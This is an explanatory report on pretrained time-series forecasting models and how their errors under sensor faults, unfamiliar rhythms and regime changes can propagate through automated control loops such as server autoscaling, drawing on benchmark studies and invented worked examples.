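# How general-purpose pretrained forecasters fail inside automated control and operations loops

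## What is a pretrained forecaster, and how does it come to control anything?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a city's hourly electricity demand or the number of requests a website receives each minute. For decades, analysts forecast a series by fitting a statistical model to it and checking the model, then repeated the work for the next series. A pretrained forecaster replaces these separate models with a single neural network, which its developers train on many unrelated time series and which then forecasts series it was not trained on. Researchers also call this network a "time series foundation model", and they use the term "zero-shot forecasting" for applying it to a new series without further training.

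A forecast has consequences only when a person or a program acts on it, for example by starting a power plant, renting servers, lowering the heating or selling a contract. When software acts without waiting for a person, errors in the forecast directly affect the action. How they affect it depends on how the model produces its numbers and on the rule that turns those numbers into a decision.

### From a context window to a range of forecasts

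The input is a context window, the stretch of recent history that the user supplies for one forecast. Amazon's Chronos-2 model accepts up to 8,192 past time steps and forecasts up to 1,024 steps ahead (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026). It also accepts covariates, which are other series, such as temperature or a planned control setting, that help forecast the target.

Series differ enormously in scale, so the software first rescales each window by the window's own mean μ and standard deviation σ. This step is instance normalization. A reading x becomes

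z = (x − μ) / σ

and the software later converts each output z back into μ + σz. If a window has a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 500, a reading of 4,750 enters the network as 1.5, and an output of 1.8 comes back as a forecast of 4,900. A window with the same shape at ten times the scale gives the network exactly the same input. One network can therefore serve very different series, but it loses sight of the absolute level (which also matters for alarms that are supposed to detect drift). Some models compress extremes as well. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*, apply an inverse hyperbolic sine after the rescaling, a function that is nearly linear around zero and logarithmic far from it. A reading 20 standard deviations above the mean then enters the network as about 3.7.

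Next, the software cuts the window into patches, which are short runs of consecutive points. Google's TimesFM-3 uses patches of 32 points, so a window of 512 readings becomes 16 patches (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*). Each patch becomes a token, the basic unit that the network processes. The first Chronos model instead assigned each rescaled value to one of a fixed set of bins and treated the bins like words in a language model. This method loses precision because all values in a bin share one token (Chen and Wang, 2026, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*).

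The output is a set of quantiles for every future step. The 90th percentile, for instance, is the value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. Developers obtain quantiles by training with an asymmetric penalty, the pinball loss, which Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025), in *Moirai 2.0*, define for quantile level q, outcome y and forecast ŷ as

- q(y − ŷ) if the outcome is at or above the forecast,
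- (1 − q)(ŷ − y) if the outcome is below it.

At q = 0.9, a forecast that is 100 units too low gets a penalty of 90, and one that is 100 units too high gets a penalty of 10. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the outcome exceeds the forecast a tenth of the time.

TimesFM-3, Toto 2.0 (from the monitoring company Datadog) and Moirai 2.0 (from Salesforce) all produce nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) notes that TimesFM-3's "point" forecast is the median. An operator who needs enough capacity 99 times in 100 has to add a margin by some other method, because none of these three models produces the 99th percentile. Chronos-2 does produce the 1st and 99th percentiles.

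Training fixes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how inputs become outputs. Chronos-2 has 120 million of them, TimesFM-3 about 330 million and the largest Toto 2.0 about 2.5 billion. These weights stay the same when a new user submits a series. Chen and Wang explain that only the weighting the network computes over different parts of the window changes, so the model adapts only through the history that the user supplies. A company that uses a classical method such as exponential smoothing fits a model to its own series and can refit it when conditions change, whereas companies that download the same pretrained forecaster all run identical weights, including any defect in them. Shamieh reports in *Datadog AI Research Lab Spotlight* that Datadog's model has passed 9 million downloads.

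Training data differ considerably between developers. TimesFM-3 learned from more than a trillion time points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and synthetic series. The base models in *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) learned from a mix of 42.5% Datadog's own computer telemetry and the rest synthetic data, with no public data. A utility or hospital that adopts one of these models is relying on its own series to resemble the training data.

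### From a forecast to an action

Autoscaling, which automatically adjusts the number of servers behind an online service, is an example of how a forecast comes to control something. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Measurement.** A meter records the load every five minutes. The latest 512 readings, about 43 hours, form the context window. Their mean is 4,000 requests per second.
2. **Forecast.** New servers need ten minutes to start, so the software requests a forecast for ten minutes ahead. The 10th percentile is 3,800 requests per second, the median 4,200 and the 90th percentile 4,900.
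3. **Policy.** The policy is the rule that turns a forecast into an action. Here it requires enough servers for the 90th percentile. Each server handles 100 requests per second, so the answer is 49.
4. **Action.** The service has 44 servers running, and the software starts five more.
5. **New measurement.** Ten minutes later the load is 4,600. The 49 servers cope, the new reading joins the context window, and the cycle repeats, 288 times a day.

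If the policy had used the median instead, the same forecast would have led to 42 servers, and 400 requests per second would have failed or waited. If the meter counts only completed requests, it would also have recorded a load of 4,200 rather than 4,600, and the shortage of servers would have appeared in the next context window as lower demand. This arrangement is called a closed loop because actions based on forecasts change the data that the forecaster receives next.

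The harm from a bad forecast depends on the checks between steps 3 and 4. Suppose the meter breaks while 49 servers are running and the 90th-percentile forecast falls to 400, so the policy calls for four servers. If the system only gives advice, an engineer can reject the recommendation to switch off 45 servers. Under bounded automation, the software acts alone but within preset limits. With a minimum of 30 servers and at most ten removals per cycle, the fleet shrinks to 39 and then to 30, which is far too few for a load of 4,600 but leaves the service partly working. Under full automation, the software cuts the fleet to four servers in one step.

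### How accurate are they?

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between forecast and outcome, in the units of the series. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides that error by the error of a naive baseline, usually one that repeats the values of the last season, so a score below 1 means the forecast has a smaller error than the baseline. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) describes a test on Texas electricity prices in which a pretrained forecaster's 80% intervals covered 75% of the prices, and extreme spikes remained difficult to forecast.

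Developers compare their models mainly on two public collections of tasks. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from fields such as energy, retail and weather. *t0* (2026), the technical report on The Forecasting Company's model, notes that GIFT-Eval's series are mostly univariate and give covariates little or no role. Fev-bench has 100 tasks, 68 of which involve several related series or covariates. It reports a skill score, which is the average percentage improvement over the seasonal baseline.

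Jain and Sen reported in August 2026 that TimesFM-3 ranked first among pretrained models on both lists. The scores below come from The Forecasting Company, a competitor that ranks its own model third on each. A dash means the company's published ranking has no score.

| Model | GIFT-Eval MASE (lower is better) | fev-bench skill (higher is better) | Standing in the developers' own report |
|---|---|---|---|
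| TimesFM-3 | 0.667 | 48.7% | First on both (Jain and Sen) |
| Chronos-2 | – | 47.3% | First on fev-bench, against older rivals (Ansari and colleagues) |
| TiRex-2 | 0.697 | 45.5% | Behind Chronos-2 on fev-bench skill (Podest and colleagues) |
| Toto 2.0, 2.5 billion weights | 0.696 | 44.4% | First on GIFT-Eval in June 2026 (Khwaja and colleagues) |
| Moirai 2.0 | – | – | Fifth of 37 on GIFT-Eval in November 2025 (Liu and colleagues) |

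Whether a forecaster ranks first depends on which models it is compared with. Ansari and colleagues published their comparison in October 2026, but it tests Chronos-2 against TimesFM-2.5 and the first Toto, not against their successors. The differences are also small. On GIFT-Eval, the three scored models all cut the baseline's error by roughly a third, and the best is about 4% ahead of the other two.

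Such averages can hide differences between types of series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a test from outside the developers' reports, sorted series into eight structural types. TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE on five of them. On one type, Moirai 2.0 (1.524) and Toto 2.0 (1.649) did slightly worse than a naive forecast (1.514). Even on a single series, a forecast can score well and still miss the spikes, which are what matter to an autoscaler. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built the TIME benchmark, show a TimesFM 2.5 forecast that missed the distinct spikes in a series despite a favourable MASE of 0.662.

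The statistician Rob Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, accepts that these models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, since one model can now serve every series without selection or tuning, but not that anyone has demonstrated a general gain in accuracy. Citing a 2024 critique by Christoph Bergmeir, he objects that developers often compare their models with badly implemented statistical methods or leave out the strong ones. The fev-bench results address part of this objection because they include automatically tuned classical models and an ensemble of them. Chronos-2's skill score for point forecasts there is 11.8 percentage points above that of the best method trained for each task. Hyndman also complains that benchmarks rarely report robustness to structural breaks, the handling of irregular or missing data, or how users would detect a failure.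 The fev-bench results do not resolve these omissions, which are serious for a forecaster inside a control loop.

Khwaja, Woo and colleagues at Datadog concede some of the same points in a company post also titled *Toto 2.0*. They list drift, mode collapse and structural breakdown beyond the training context as failures that classical baselines "never had".

Hyndman's other objection is leakage, the presence of test data in the training data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) traced 401 datasets through the published work on 22 models. All but 6% of the datasets had been used to pretrain or fine-tune at least one of the models. Overlaps are hard to spot because repositories rename, rescale and resample the same data; one electricity dataset circulates under at least three names. Leakage can also be indirect. A model trained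 on the German DAX share index through the 2020 crash has learned the shape of that crash. It can reproduce that shape when tested on the American S&P 500 over the same weeks, but a deployed model has no such data about a future shock.

Developers have responded in different ways to leakage, the overlap between training data and benchmarks. Podest and colleagues trained a separate version of TiRex-2 for each benchmark, without the overlapping datasets. They excluded the standard Chronos-2 from their zero-shot comparison on GIFT-Eval because its training had included parts of that collection. Toto 2.0 was pretrained without public data, so its results are stronger evidence of transfer to new fields. Qiao and colleagues assembled TIME from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Pretrained models still perform well on it. The three largest Toto 2.0 models led in June 2026,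 and TimesFM-3 led in August. Leakage therefore does not fully explain the models' accuracy, though it makes any exact margin doubtful.

### Who uses them, and for what?

NextEra Energy (2025) announced that it would combine TimesFM 2.5 with a weather model and power-flow modelling, which calculates how electricity moves through a grid. In the Google Cloud article *Charging up*, Smith reports that the deployment is under way and mentions "deep insights into system optimization" and a foundation for planning. That language suggests that people use the forecasts as advice, but Smith does not specify who or what acts on them.

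Salesforce comes closest to an automated loop. Its Data 360 platform offers forecasts from Moirai 2.0 for sales, service demand, inventory and similar quantities. *Forecasting Without the Data Science Team* (Wadhwa, 2026) describes several ways to use them. One is for a person to analyze them on a dashboard. Another is to store them in the company's data to "drive automated decisions". Wadhwa mentions no human approval when describing this second use, but does say that the product does not remove the need for human judgment. Whether a person intervenes presumably depends on what each customer builds.

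Datadog moved Toto from research into production. In its first post about the model, the company said that no production system used it yet. Shamieh later reported that Toto was forecasting customers' cloud costs and had outperformed the previous model. She does not mention whether a person reads those forecasts before they trigger any action.

The models in use are not always the top-ranked ones. NextEra's model is a generation old, and the downloadable weights of TimesFM-3 are licensed only for non-commercial use, according to Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*.

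### What counts as evidence of failure?

These accounts show that companies use pretrained forecasters for real work, but none describes a loop in detail, including its policy, limits and record of errors. Evidence about failures inside such loops therefore has to come from three kinds of source.

Tests of the models, including the benchmarks above, supply recorded, synthetic or deliberately damaged data and score the output. They examine pretrained forecasters directly, but no action follows from the forecast. Even a trading backtest usually does not form a complete loop. In one reported by The Forecasting Company, simulated electricity trades triggered by forecasts made $14.94 million in profit, against $11.82 million for a strategy that always sold short and used no forecast. The calculation assumed that the trades did not affect prices, and the testers chose each model's strategy with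 hindsight.

Closed-loop simulations connect a forecaster and a policy to a simulated building, market or server fleet, so that actions change the later data. Their results are only as good as the simulated response to each action, and many use simpler forecasters.

Incidents in other automated systems have caused damage in power grids, markets and cloud operations. Most of the documented cases involved older forecasting methods or automation with no forecaster at all. They can establish that a mechanism causes harm in practice, but not how often a pretrained forecaster would trigger it.

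## What do these models do with faulty or unfamiliar data?

A forecaster can fail because its input is wrong or unfamiliar, even when the process behind the data has not changed. For example, a thermometer gets stuck on one reading, a network link drops an hour of readings, or a company supplies a series unlike anything in the training data. A change in the process itself is a different problem, because the latest readings are then correct and the older ones are misleading. Nearly all the evidence on input failures comes from tests of pretrained models in which no action follows the forecast, so showing how an error leads to harm requires an example.

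### A sensor that sticks for an hour

In this example with invented numbers, the autoscaling service again reads the load every five minutes and rents enough servers for the 90th-percentile forecast. At 07:00 the load is 4,200 requests per second and begins its morning climb of 100 every five minutes, but the meter sticks at 4,200. By 08:00 it has repeated that reading twelve times, while the true load has reached 5,400.

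The twelve false readings lower the window's mean by only about 15 requests per second, or 3% of the window's standard deviation of 500, so a check on the mean would show nothing unusual. But the newest reading enters the network as 0.4 instead of the correct 2.8.

The forecast depends on how much weight the model gives to the last hour. If it mostly continues the flat stretch, the 90th percentile for 08:10 might be 4,400 requests per second, and the policy rents 44 servers. The true load at 08:10 is 5,600, so 1,200 requests per second fail or wait. If the model mostly repeats the previous morning, which is still in the window, it forecasts the climb and the policy rents enough servers. A strong learned tendency to forecast daily cycles helps here.

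The fault can still distort forecasts after the meter recovers. At 08:05 the meter works again and reports 5,500, an apparent jump of 1,300 in five minutes. A model that extends this jump will make the service rent far too many servers. At 07:00 the next day, the model's input window covers about the last 43 hours and includes only one earlier climb between 07:00 and 08:00, which the faulty meter recorded as flat. A model that repeats the previous morning therefore forecasts no climb, even though the meter now works.

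Missing readings are easier to handle than a stuck sensor. The *t0* model, for instance, flags each missing step and leaves it out of the mean and standard deviation used for rescaling. A stuck sensor's readings look ordinary, so they go unflagged unless other software detects the repetition.

### How much do faults raise the error?

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2 on this kind of fault. They damaged the input histories of four real datasets (air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeway traffic) with eight faults, including stuck sensors, noise, drift and gaps, and varied the severity of each from zero to a preset maximum. They scored the forecasts from clean and damaged histories against the same true outcome, using the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared forecast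 errors.

On the transformer data, stuck sensors raised Chronos-2's MSE from 0.496 to 0.718, a factor of 1.45. For the other six methods, the worst fault multiplied the error by only 1.06 to 1.31. Chronos-2 also degraded more than the other methods on the traffic data. It held up better on air quality and wind power, but there its forecasts from clean data were no more accurate than repeating the last value. The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to Chronos-2: each window held only 96 hourly readings, about 1% of the model's maximum input, and five of the other methods had been trained on each dataset.

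*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger effects. It tested 21 models on six datasets covering energy, electricity load and weather. Three of the models were pretrained (TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai), in versions older than the current leaders. The others ranged from a rule that repeats the last value to neural networks trained on each dataset. Every model received 336 readings and forecast the next 96, once from the clean history and once from a damaged copy. The researchers added faults to the history at five levels of severity, placing each where it would disturb the forecast most, and left the values to be forecast unchanged.

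| Fault mode | Damage to the history | TimesFM | Chronos | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A spike, burst or brief shift, displaced or stretched in time | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Dependency fracture | Related series react to a shared event with the wrong delay, size or direction | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Regime-transition missingness | The later readings take on a false trend, cycle and volatility, and blocks of readings disappear | 87,200% | 69,000% | 45,800% |
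| Cascading failure | A faulty sensor's error spreads to other series, which then lose readings | 10,200% | 5,800% | 4,900% |

The percentages are median increases in MSE. The main summary measure is the robustness ratio,

r = MSE on damaged histories / MSE on clean histories

so r = 1 means that the faults did no harm. Averaged over the datasets, r was 555 for TimesFM, 512 for Chronos and 366 for Moirai, the three worst values of all 21 models. The worst model trained on each dataset, TimeXer, had a ratio of 301. Two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU, had ratios of 1.07 and 1.14. Zhao and colleagues count any ratio of 10 or more as catastrophic, and all 884 such failures occurred in the last two fault modes.

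Zhao and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that pretrained models are among the best on clean data and the most fragile under faults. TimesFM ranked second by MSE on clean data, but Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th. The order of fragility also depends on the average used. When they ranked the models by median increase in error, to limit the influence of a few extreme cases, TimesFM was 18th in robustness, Chronos 17th and Moirai 10th. iTransformer, a network trained on each dataset, came last.

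The ratio of error under faults to clean error exaggerates differences between models when the clean error is very small. On the Electricity dataset, faults raised TimesFM's MSE from about 0.10 to 214, a ratio of 2,090. They raised the MSE of the naive method, which repeats the last value, from about 2.0 to 171, a ratio of 85. TimesFM's ratio is 24 times as high, but its error under faults is only 25% larger. Zhao and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that the pretrained models also had the largest absolute increases in error, between 152 and 165 on average. But those increases were 19% to 29% larger than the naive method's increase of 128, a much smaller gap than the one between the ratios.

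Scores near 0.5 on clean data imply that the errors are in standardized units. An average MSE of 163 corresponds to a typical miss of about 13 standard deviations, which a simple limit on plausible forecasts would catch in a control loop. The much smaller errors from a stuck sensor could pass the same limit.

### Why would pretraining make a model fragile?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models rely on strong learned expectations that series are periodic and smooth and that related series move together. When a fault breaks these patterns in the history, the fixed weights cannot adapt, and the expectations amplify the error. Zhao and colleagues call this mechanism "plausible" but ran no experiment to test it. The naive method has no learned expectations, yet its error rose almost as much, which is evidence against this mechanism as a full explanation.

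A simpler explanation that fits most of the results is that the two damaging fault modes put false levels and trends into the history, and any method that follows recent readings carries them into the forecast. The test penalizes this because the faults don't change the true future values. After a real change of regime, following the latest readings would be correct. The recurrent networks may be robust because they respond weakly to recent input, which would also make them slow to follow real changes.

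Instance normalization probably contributes to errors on faulty data, because it adds the window's mean, including any false readings, back into the forecast. Windmann and colleagues added a version of it to four types of network. It reduced error on clean data for two of the four datasets, but increased the average degradation under faults on every dataset and in every repetition. Windmann and colleagues had trained these networks on each dataset, so the result shows the mechanism in a different kind of forecaster, although pretrained models use the same kind of rescaling.

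### Rhythms that were rare in training

Pretrained models can also forecast poorly on undamaged data. Windmann and colleagues cite a test on cloud data in which these models produced chaotic forecasts. One proposed cause is spectral shift. Any series can be broken down into cycles that repeat at different frequencies, and a spectral shift occurs when the dominant frequencies in a user's series were rare or absent in the pretraining data.

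Wang, Ennadir and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *Frequency Matters*, after a disappointing result at King, the company behind the mobile game Candy Crush Saga. They used MOMENT, a pretrained model for several time series tasks, to predict from up to 512 rounds of play whether a player would buy something within 30 days. They kept MOMENT's weights fixed and trained only a small output layer. On data from about two months later, MOMENT was 70% accurate, compared with 80% for a decision-tree method and 92% for PatchTST, a network trained on the game data. The dominant frequencies in the game data differed from those in two of MOMENT's training datasets. The accuracy results can't show that this difference was the cause, because PatchTST could also adjust all of its weights to the game.

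In a controlled experiment, the researchers extracted the dominant frequencies from six of MOMENT's training datasets and built artificial signals from sine waves, either within the same frequency band or in a shifted one. A small trained layer then estimated the frequencies in each signal from MOMENT's output. The mean squared error was higher in the shifted band for all six datasets, by 8% to 78%.

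This is evidence that MOMENT represents unfamiliar frequencies less well, but the task was not forecasting, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model. Spectral bias is also a possible confounder, because neural networks generally learn fast cycles less readily than slow ones, and the shifted band in the main design contains faster cycles. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) links spectral bias to the frequency bias of pretrained forecasters. Some of the gap might therefore remain even if the model had trained on both bands.

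Zero-shot forecasts show a similar pattern. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested TimesFM on artificial signals, some made of regular sine waves and others of irregular combinations. Over 128 steps, its mean absolute error was 0.13 on one regular set and 1.13 on one irregular set, although irregular signals are harder for any method because the window may not show a full cycle. On two years of daily electricity use from a single home, TimesFM had an error of 4.49 even after further training on that home's data, compared with 4.28 for a network with fewer than 50,000 weights trained on the home alone.

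These models sometimes work on unfamiliar data. *Beyond Earthbound Benchmarks* describes a zero-shot test on satellite telemetry, which is far from the usual benchmarks. Most of the four pretrained models tested beat a seasonal baseline.

A model can also fail on good data if the history is too long. In tests on French electricity prices in *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026), Chronos-2 scored 71 (higher is better) with about 8,000 past steps, roughly its stated limit. With the full history of 52,392 steps, its score fell to −42. On Belgian prices, TiRex-2 scored between 52 and 54 at every length. An engineer who adds history to improve a forecast can therefore cause a failure.

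### Patterns that should be easy

In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the complications of real data by testing Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 artificial processes. Their benchmark, SimpleTimeBench, includes straight lines, exponential growth, sine waves, pure noise and random walks, in which each step is random. They gave the models 208 readings and asked for the next 48.

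Chronos-2 forecast several patterns almost perfectly. On straight lines, its error was about 1% of the error from forecasting the historical mean. But all three models (Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai) underestimated exponential growth, and Chronos-2's forecasts moved only about half as much per step as the true series. The forecasts were also biased towards the historical mean. On trends and periodic signals, an unbiased forecast should err towards the mean half the time, but Toto did so 66% of the time, Chronos-2 69% and Moirai 80%. In an autoscaler, this bias would leave too few servers running when demand grows rapidly.

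The researchers also supplied leading indicators, covariates that move before the target does. Each indicator was an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so the window already contained every value to be forecast. On random walks, the indicator reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value, although a model that used it correctly would have had no error. When the researchers supplied the copy without a delay, as a covariate with known future values, Chronos-2 reproduced it almost perfectly, so its difficulty is with the delay. Moirai became much worse with any covariate. Its relative error rose from 1.07 to 4.75 with an unrelated random walk and to 5.06 with the perfect indicator.

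Fine-tuning (further training on selected data) reduced some of these errors in Chronos-2. Training on exponential series more than halved its percentage error on them, so instance normalization does not make such growth impossible to forecast. Training on leading indicators reduced its relative error on random walks from 1.02 to 0.77, which is still far from zero.

The same training raised the error on Cauchy noise, which contains frequent extreme values, from 0.86 to 0.98 times that of forecasting the mean. Percentage errors also rose sharply on several other kinds of noise, partly because percentage error becomes very large when true values are near zero. On normally distributed noise, for example, the percentage error more than quadrupled even though the error relative to forecasting the mean fell by 28%. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained Chronos-2 on all the processes together,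 the median gains were under 5%, and the model still made little use of the leading indicators. They suspect a limit in the architecture but acknowledge that longer or different training might help.

The same weakness appeared on the Delaware River, where changes in flow at an upstream gauge reach a downstream gauge about 14 hours later. The test compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 weights trained on the river data. Adding the upstream readings cut DLinear's MASE from 8.82 to 6.69 and Chronos-2's from 7.16 to 6.74, which erased Chronos-2's lead. Around the highest peak in the test period, Chronos-2's forecast was too low and too late, and adding the upstream readings barely changed it.

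## What happens when the process being forecast changes regime?

A regime is a period in which a process follows one stable pattern, such as free-flowing traffic or normal winter electricity demand. When the regime changes, the effect on a pretrained forecaster depends on whether the new pattern appeared earlier in its input window, only in its pretraining data, or in neither.

The autoscaling service can encounter all of these cases. Its window covers about 43 hours, so it always includes the previous night, and the nightly lull is a return to a regime already in the window. The window usually includes no public holiday, but the pretraining data probably contain many, so the model has to match the first few holiday readings to a pattern it learned in training. The service might also gain a customer whose machines send bursts of requests at irregular hours, a regime found in neither the window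 nor the training data. A longer window can include an earlier holiday, but users can rarely check what the training data contain.

Most of the evidence below comes from tests of pretrained forecasters in which no action follows the forecast.

### A test on freeway traffic

Speeds on a busy freeway switch abruptly between about 65 mph and a crawl. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used these switches to test three pretrained models from 2024: the original Chronos, a faster variant called Chronos-Bolt, and Moirai 1.1. They gave each model 14 hours of five-minute readings from detectors in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area that often recorded congestion, and asked for forecasts up to an hour ahead.

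Regime-stratified evaluation scores traffic speed forecasts separately for each regime. A forecast period is free flow if every speed in it is above 55 mph, congested if every speed is below 25 mph, and a transition otherwise. For forecasts an hour ahead in the Bay Area, the mean absolute error was about 3 mph overall but about 11 mph in transitions. In Los Angeles, it was about 6 mph overall and about 10 mph in transitions.

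The prediction intervals also failed in transitions. In free flow, the models' 90% intervals covered close to 90% of observations. The table shows their coverage in transitions for forecasts made an hour ahead.

| Method | Los Angeles | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| First Chronos | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 68.6% | 54.9% |
| Moirai 1.1 | 80.3% | 71.6% |
| Past speeds at the same detector, with no forecasting model | 81.6% | 81.7% |

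Wang, Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the forecasts. At the edge of a jam, traffic will either keep flowing at about 65 mph or drop below 20 mph, so the distribution of likely speeds has two peaks. The models instead produced a single range centred between the peaks, at speeds that rarely last. A standard correction that widens intervals after recent misses raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage in the Bay Area only from 54.9% to 56.1%. Replacing some of its forecast samples with past speeds from the same detector restored the missing peak and raised coverage to 71.2%, but this method widened the intervals by roughly 50% to 80% across the tests.

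The researchers sorted the periods by the speeds that actually occurred, which no forecaster could know in advance. Even an ideal forecaster can have low coverage in periods selected because something unusual happened. If a road jams on one morning in twenty, a 90% interval can correctly leave out the jam and so have zero coverage on the jammed mornings. But the method based on past speeds still had about 82% coverage under the same sorting, so better coverage was possible. That method was much less accurate overall, with an average error of 12.9 mph in Los Angeles.

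### How an average hides a bad regime

Suppose that transitions make up 5% of all hours (these numbers are invented). Model A has an average error of 2 mph in stable traffic and 11 mph in transitions. Model B has errors of 1.5 mph and 18 mph. Their overall errors are

- A: 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 11 = 2.45 mph
- B: 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 18 = 2.33 mph

Model B ranks first, although its error in transitions is 64% larger. Overall coverage can also hide poor performance in transitions. If 90% intervals cover 92% of outcomes in stable traffic and 55% in transitions, overall coverage is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 55, or about 90%, so the intervals look perfectly calibrated.

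*Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (2026) reports that Chronos-2's 80% intervals generally cover close to 80% of outcomes on transport data. That figure is an aggregate, so coverage during regime changes could be good or poor, which limits what we can conclude about newer models.

### Accurate models with unreliable intervals

Even overall coverage varies greatly between models, and an accurate point forecast does not guarantee good coverage. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, September 2026) compared six pretrained models: Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, Toto and Sundial. The data were vehicle counts from a Romanian intersection, electricity data from the Polish grid and daily prices of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. For each model's 80% intervals,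 the paper measured the gap between the share of outcomes outside the interval and the intended 20%.

On the vehicle counts, TimesFM and Chronos-2 had the smallest point errors ten seconds ahead, and TimesFM's intervals were almost perfectly calibrated at that horizon. The intervals were meant to contain 80% of the counts, but at 30 minutes TimesFM's contained only 7% and Moirai 2.0's contained 24%. Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within six percentage points of the 80% target at every horizon.

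The 30-minute results rest on at most two forecasts, because the recording lasts only about two hours and the researchers' rule for dividing it leaves no room for more. On the Polish series, which covers 17 months, TiRex's coverage gap stayed between 0.01 and 0.04. Sundial's was about 0.45, meaning its 80% intervals contained only about 35% of outcomes. Chronos-2's gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.04 as its history grew from 120 to 624 hours. Michael and colleagues did not score regimes separately, so TiRex's coverage could still be poor during transitions despite its good average.

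### Shocks that leave no trace in the history

Two freeways have had identical speeds for the past 14 hours when police close a lane on one of them. A model that receives only past speeds gets the same input for both roads, so it produces the same forecast, which will be wrong for at least one of them. More training cannot fix this because the input does not include the lane closure.

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this limit the "Autoregressive Blindness Bound". The result comes from Xu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Intervention-Aware Forecasting*. In a simple version with one variable, the next value is

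X_next = A × X_past + B × U

where U is an outside intervention and B is the size of its effect. U has mean μ and variance σ², and the history contains no information about it. The forecast with the lowest mean squared error is A × X_past + Bμ. The remaining error is B(U − μ), so the mean squared error cannot fall below B²σ².

Suppose a closure occurs a tenth of the time and cuts the speed from 65 mph to 15 mph. Then B is −50, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the minimum error is 2,500 × 0.09 = 225, or a typical miss of 15 mph. The best forecast by this measure is 60 mph, a speed that never occurs.

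One objection is that the bound is a tautology, because a model cannot account for what it does not observe. Dai and colleagues reply that the bound refutes an implicit belief behind universal forecasters, that with enough data a model can learn a substitute for observing future interventions. They connect this to a broader claim that series from different fields share a data format but no common grammar, so training on all of them is a "category error".

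The bound does not show that pretraining across fields causes the blindness, because it applies to every forecaster that uses history alone, including exponential smoothing and a network trained on a single road. It also constrains only the size of the point forecast's error. A forecaster that assigned a 10% probability to 15 mph would describe the risk correctly even though its point forecast missed. Dai and colleagues' description of pretrained models as "confidently wrong" therefore needs separate evidence, such as the traffic results.

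The assumptions also limit where the result applies. An unprecedented shock has no known probability, so nobody can calculate σ² for it. If the effect of U levels off as U grows, the formula can overstate the minimum error, because it uses the slope at one point. The result also assumes that the history contains no information about the intervention, but roadworks often follow a timetable. In a closed loop, the controller chooses its actions from past readings, so this assumption usually fails for its own interventions.

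### Can covariates supply the missing information?

The natural way to lower this bound is to tell the model about the intervention. Xu and colleagues show that, in the linear case, knowing one independent intervention lowers the minimum error by exactly that intervention's contribution. In the lane-closure example, a covariate that announces each closure removes the full contribution of 225. Planned events and weather forecasts can be given to the model in this way, but an unexpected accident usually cannot, because no one knows about it in time.

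Even when the covariate is available, the model has to infer its effect from the window. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each history contained events that changed both the target and covariates such as a system's settings. The models then received the exact future covariates for one more event, which either repeated an earlier event or went beyond the range in the history. The score was the percentage reduction in error compared with a forecast that repeats the last value.

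Covariates help pretrained forecasters more when a known regime returns than when a new one begins. TimesFM-3 scored about 75% on repeated events and about 42% on new ones, while TS-ICL, another pretrained forecaster, fell from 80% to 24%. When new events changed five covariates at once, the best pretrained forecaster scored only 27%. Chronos-2's score on new events rose from 6% to 35% as the number of past events in the window increased. Simple regression methods lost more accuracy on new events than the pretrained models did.

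A covariate can become unreliable. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) compares covariates that were unreliable throughout with covariates that became unreliable only after a clean history. In the second case, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 and t0 all produced narrower intervals with lower coverage. A weather feed that degrades after working well for weeks could therefore cause a forecaster to understate the risk just when it has increased.

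### Copying the old regime

A model that keeps forecasting the old regime may be "context parroting". Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, describe this as finding the stretch of the context window that best matches the latest readings and copying what came next. The first Chronos often forecasts chaotic systems this way. Zhang and Gilpin turned the strategy into a short algorithm, which was more accurate on 135 simulated chaotic systems than all the pretrained models they tested.

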